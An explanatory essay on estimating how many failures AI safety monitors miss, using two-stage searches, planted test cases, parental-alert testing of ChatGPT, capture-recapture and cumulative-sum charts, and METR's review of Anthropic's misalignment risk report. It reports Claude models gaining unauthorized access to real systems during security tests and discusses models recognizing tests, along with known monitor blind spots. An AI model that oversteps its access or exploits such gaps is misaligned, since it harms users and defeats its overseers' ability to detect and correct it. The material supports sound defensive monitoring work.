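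Reviewers can get more from their time by starting with conversations that the first stage flagged but the second stage cleared. There are about 100,000 of these a day, and they contain about half of the monitor's misses. If reviewers check 5,000 of them and find no failures, there are at most about 60 misses a day in that group. If they instead check 5,000 conversations from all unflagged traffic and find no failures, there could still be about 6,000 misses a day. But reviewing the smaller group can't reveal failures that the first stage missed.

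A search can also miss cases because it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Later, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident.

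Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of high sensitivity. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four 5% of the time. All four also occurred in tests built by the same partner, with the same mistaken connection to the internet, so the search might do worse on incidents with a different cause.

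### Planting known cases

Developers can also send known failures through the live system and count how many raise an alarm. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 independent cases, its estimated sensitivity to such cases is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 95%. This takes a hundred conversations instead of millions. It also tests the whole path from the user's message to the reviewer's decision, so it can reveal delays, lost alerts and filters left off by mistake.

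A few planted weapons requests a day would probably have exposed Anthropic's classifier gap quickly if they had followed the same route as the contractors' chats. Requests planted in the public app might have triggered alarms as usual, without revealing the gap.

A planted conversation must contain a bad reply to test whether the monitor catches failures. The model in the running example responds acceptably in 99% of risky conversations, so a tester who only types desperate messages will rarely produce anything the monitor should flag. The developer can insert replies from past failures or connect the test accounts to a less safe model. Each planted case also needs a hidden label so that it isn't counted in the failure statistics and doesn't lead someone to call the police. Reviewers shouldn't see the label until they have made their decision.

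Planted cases measure the monitor's sensitivity only to similar failures. If they all come from the monitor's past alarms, measured sensitivity will be close to 100% regardless of what the monitor misses in real use. Failures found through complaints or random review make better tests, as do cases written by people who don't know how the monitor works. The developer has to keep these cases out of the monitor's training data.

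### Common Sense Media's test of parental alerts

Outsiders can plant cases too. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media published *ChatGPT for Teens*, a Youth AI Safety Institute assessment that tested the alerts OpenAI sends to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. The alerts are for "high-risk situations", including suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The assessment reports results from before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August.

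After the launch, testers ran 450 prompts on an account registered to a 13-year-old. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The linked parent account received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic. Before the launch, 990 prompts on another account had also produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it.

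The testers also created more than a dozen new linked accounts and posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert.

OpenAI disputes the findings. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company said much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. It also said that linking two accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media stood by its conclusions, replying that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

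Based on the Youth AI Safety Institute's dates, the first objection applies to the 990 earlier prompts but not to the 450 later ones. It doesn't seem to apply to the new accounts either, because those were free accounts and the earlier round used only paid ones. The objection about the linking delay is stronger, because the assessment doesn't give the number of accounts that had been linked for long enough.

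The headline figure of two alerts across 450 prompts is easy to misread. Dividing 2 by 251 would suggest a sensitivity of 0.8%, but many of the prompts concerned conditions for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts, and a parent may need only one alert per crisis. Counted by topic, the account produced an alert for both suicide or self-harm and disordered eating. (Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated when the testers continued, so a parent might still have misjudged the danger.)

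The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more damaging. If 13 independent accounts should each have produced an alert and none did, the monitor's sensitivity to such accounts is below about 21%, at 95% confidence. If only six had been linked long enough, the limit is 39%. The real limits are somewhat higher because the accounts share four scripts between them and so are not independent.

The Institute infers that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of any one message. That is possible, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid and had probably been linked for longer. One alert came on August 28, three days after the later round of testing began, which is hard to explain if alerts require weeks of history, unless testers had used the account before. Testers could get a clearer answer by using linked accounts for homework for a month and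 only then introducing a crisis.

The test can't establish the monitor's sensitivity in real use. Real teenagers may have older accounts and express themselves less directly, and nobody knows how often their crises resemble the four scripts. The test of new accounts also included no teenagers who weren't in crisis, so it can't show how many needless alerts parents would get if OpenAI lowered its threshold. Still, the test shows that parents shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a child is safe.

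### Comparing independent channels

Developers also learn of failures from other sources, such as users' complaints or a second monitor. They can use the overlap between two sources to estimate how many failures both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark some, release them and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose that in some period a monitor finds 40 confirmed failures and users report 20, and that 10 failures are on both lists. The monitor found half of the failures that users reported. If it finds half of all failures, its 40 must be half of the total:

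estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = (40 × 20) / 10 = 80

The two channels together found 50 different failures, so about 30 remain unknown. Because these numbers are small, the 95% interval for the total number of failures is wide, from roughly 60 to 120.

That calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. In practice, both channels tend to catch the same obvious failures, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 120 failures, 40 obvious and 80 subtle.

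| Kind of failure | True number | Found by the monitor | Reported by users | Found by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 40 | 30 | 12 | 9 |
| Subtle | 80 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 80. Applying it to each kind separately gives 40 and 80, which add up to the correct 120. But the second estimate depends on a single failure that both channels found, and one more match would halve it. Failures that neither channel could detect don't affect the calculation, however many there are.

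Other errors make the estimate too high. If the monitor blocks a bad reply before the user sees it, the user has nothing to report, and the overlap shrinks. The counted overlap also shrinks when staff don't notice that a complaint and an alarm concern the same conversation. If they match only 5 of the 10 shared cases, the estimate doubles to 160.

Two language models that read the same text work poorly together for this method because they often make the same mistakes. User reports are more independent, but they can miss serious failures. For example, a user who wanted encouragement to die may be satisfied with a harmful reply and not report it.

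### Telling a change from chance

A monitor that misses a stable share of failures can still reveal that a system is becoming more dangerous. Suppose reviewers normally confirm 10 failures a day. If failures occur independently, chance alone will produce 15 or more on about one day in 12. A single day with 15 therefore proves little. But a week at that rate means 105 failures instead of the expected 70, and the probability of at least that many by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. (Real counts usually vary more than this, because one user can account for several failures, so a developer should compare the variation with its own past data.)

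Waiting for the end of each week wastes time if the change is large. A cumulative-sum chart, which Page introduced for factory inspection in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), adds up small excesses day by day:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's failures − allowance)

The allowance lies between the normal count and the count the developer wants to detect. If the normal count is 10 and the developer wants to detect a count of 15, an allowance of 12 is reasonable. The chart signals a change when the sum exceeds a limit, which in this example is also 15.

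| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed failures | 9 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Sum | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 16 |

No single day is unusual, but the sum passes the limit on day 7. With these settings, detecting a rise to 15 failures a day takes about six days on average, and false signals occur roughly once every three years. A lower limit would detect increases sooner but produce more false signals.

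The developer should keep a second chart to detect falls in the rate of flagged cases, because a fall may only mean that the monitor has become less sensitive. Planted cases can help check this, since the developer knows how many there are. If the monitor also flags a smaller share of those, it has probably become less sensitive.

Confirmed failures can also rise without the model getting worse. If an update raises the monitor's sensitivity from 60% to 90%, 10 confirmed failures a day become 15. Running the old and new monitors on the same saved conversations would show whether the update caused the rise. Failures will also rise if more people in distress start using the product, but the number of risky conversations should then rise by a similar proportion. If neither the monitor nor the users have changed, the model is the most likely cause, especially if the rise began with a new release.

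A change in users can still make the model's replies worse on average, for instance if the new users write in a language it handles badly. These failures need fixing, but going back to the previous model may not help.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators can also judge whether a company's methods would reveal a danger if there were one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and rated that risk as low. METR reviewed that part of the report in October.

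In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

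Finding nothing is more reassuring when the monitoring is more likely to reveal a high risk. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If monitoring would reveal a high risk 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If monitoring would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%.

Anthropic believes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and its tests of the current models. But it acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that harmful behavior limited to particular situations may be harder to find than it expects.

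Anthropic had raised its own risk rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that it did so because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but still said its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating. So Anthropic and METR disagree less about the level of risk than about how much the evidence can establish.

METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the company's account of its monitoring without testing the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

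### Harm that monitoring can't reveal in time

Some harm is visible only outside the chat. A user might ask an ordinary question about a medicine, get an accurate answer and take an overdose a week later. A reviewer who read the conversation would see no failure, so the case would not lower the monitor's measured sensitivity. A relative or a coroner might make the connection, but only if they knew about the chat. Developers can give families and investigators a way to report such cases, then search for similar conversations, but some cases will still go unreported.

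Privacy rules and users' choices prevent the developer from reading other conversations. With a business customer's permission, a developer can plant test cases in the customer's private system to check that the monitor works there, but this won't reveal how often real failures occur in conversations the developer can't read. Parental alerts also don't cover teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account, and teenagers who register as adults may not get the teen protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, with testers writing as young teenagers. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it never switched an account to the teen version.

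The rarest catastrophes may have no earlier failures to count. If a model gives real help with a mass-casualty weapon once in eight years, the number of confirmed failures will stay at zero until someone discovers the first case, perhaps after an attack. Developers can watch for more frequent warning signs, such as a rise in blocked requests about dangerous pathogens. But someone who gets a useful answer on the first try, in words the monitor doesn't recognize, leaves no such sign.
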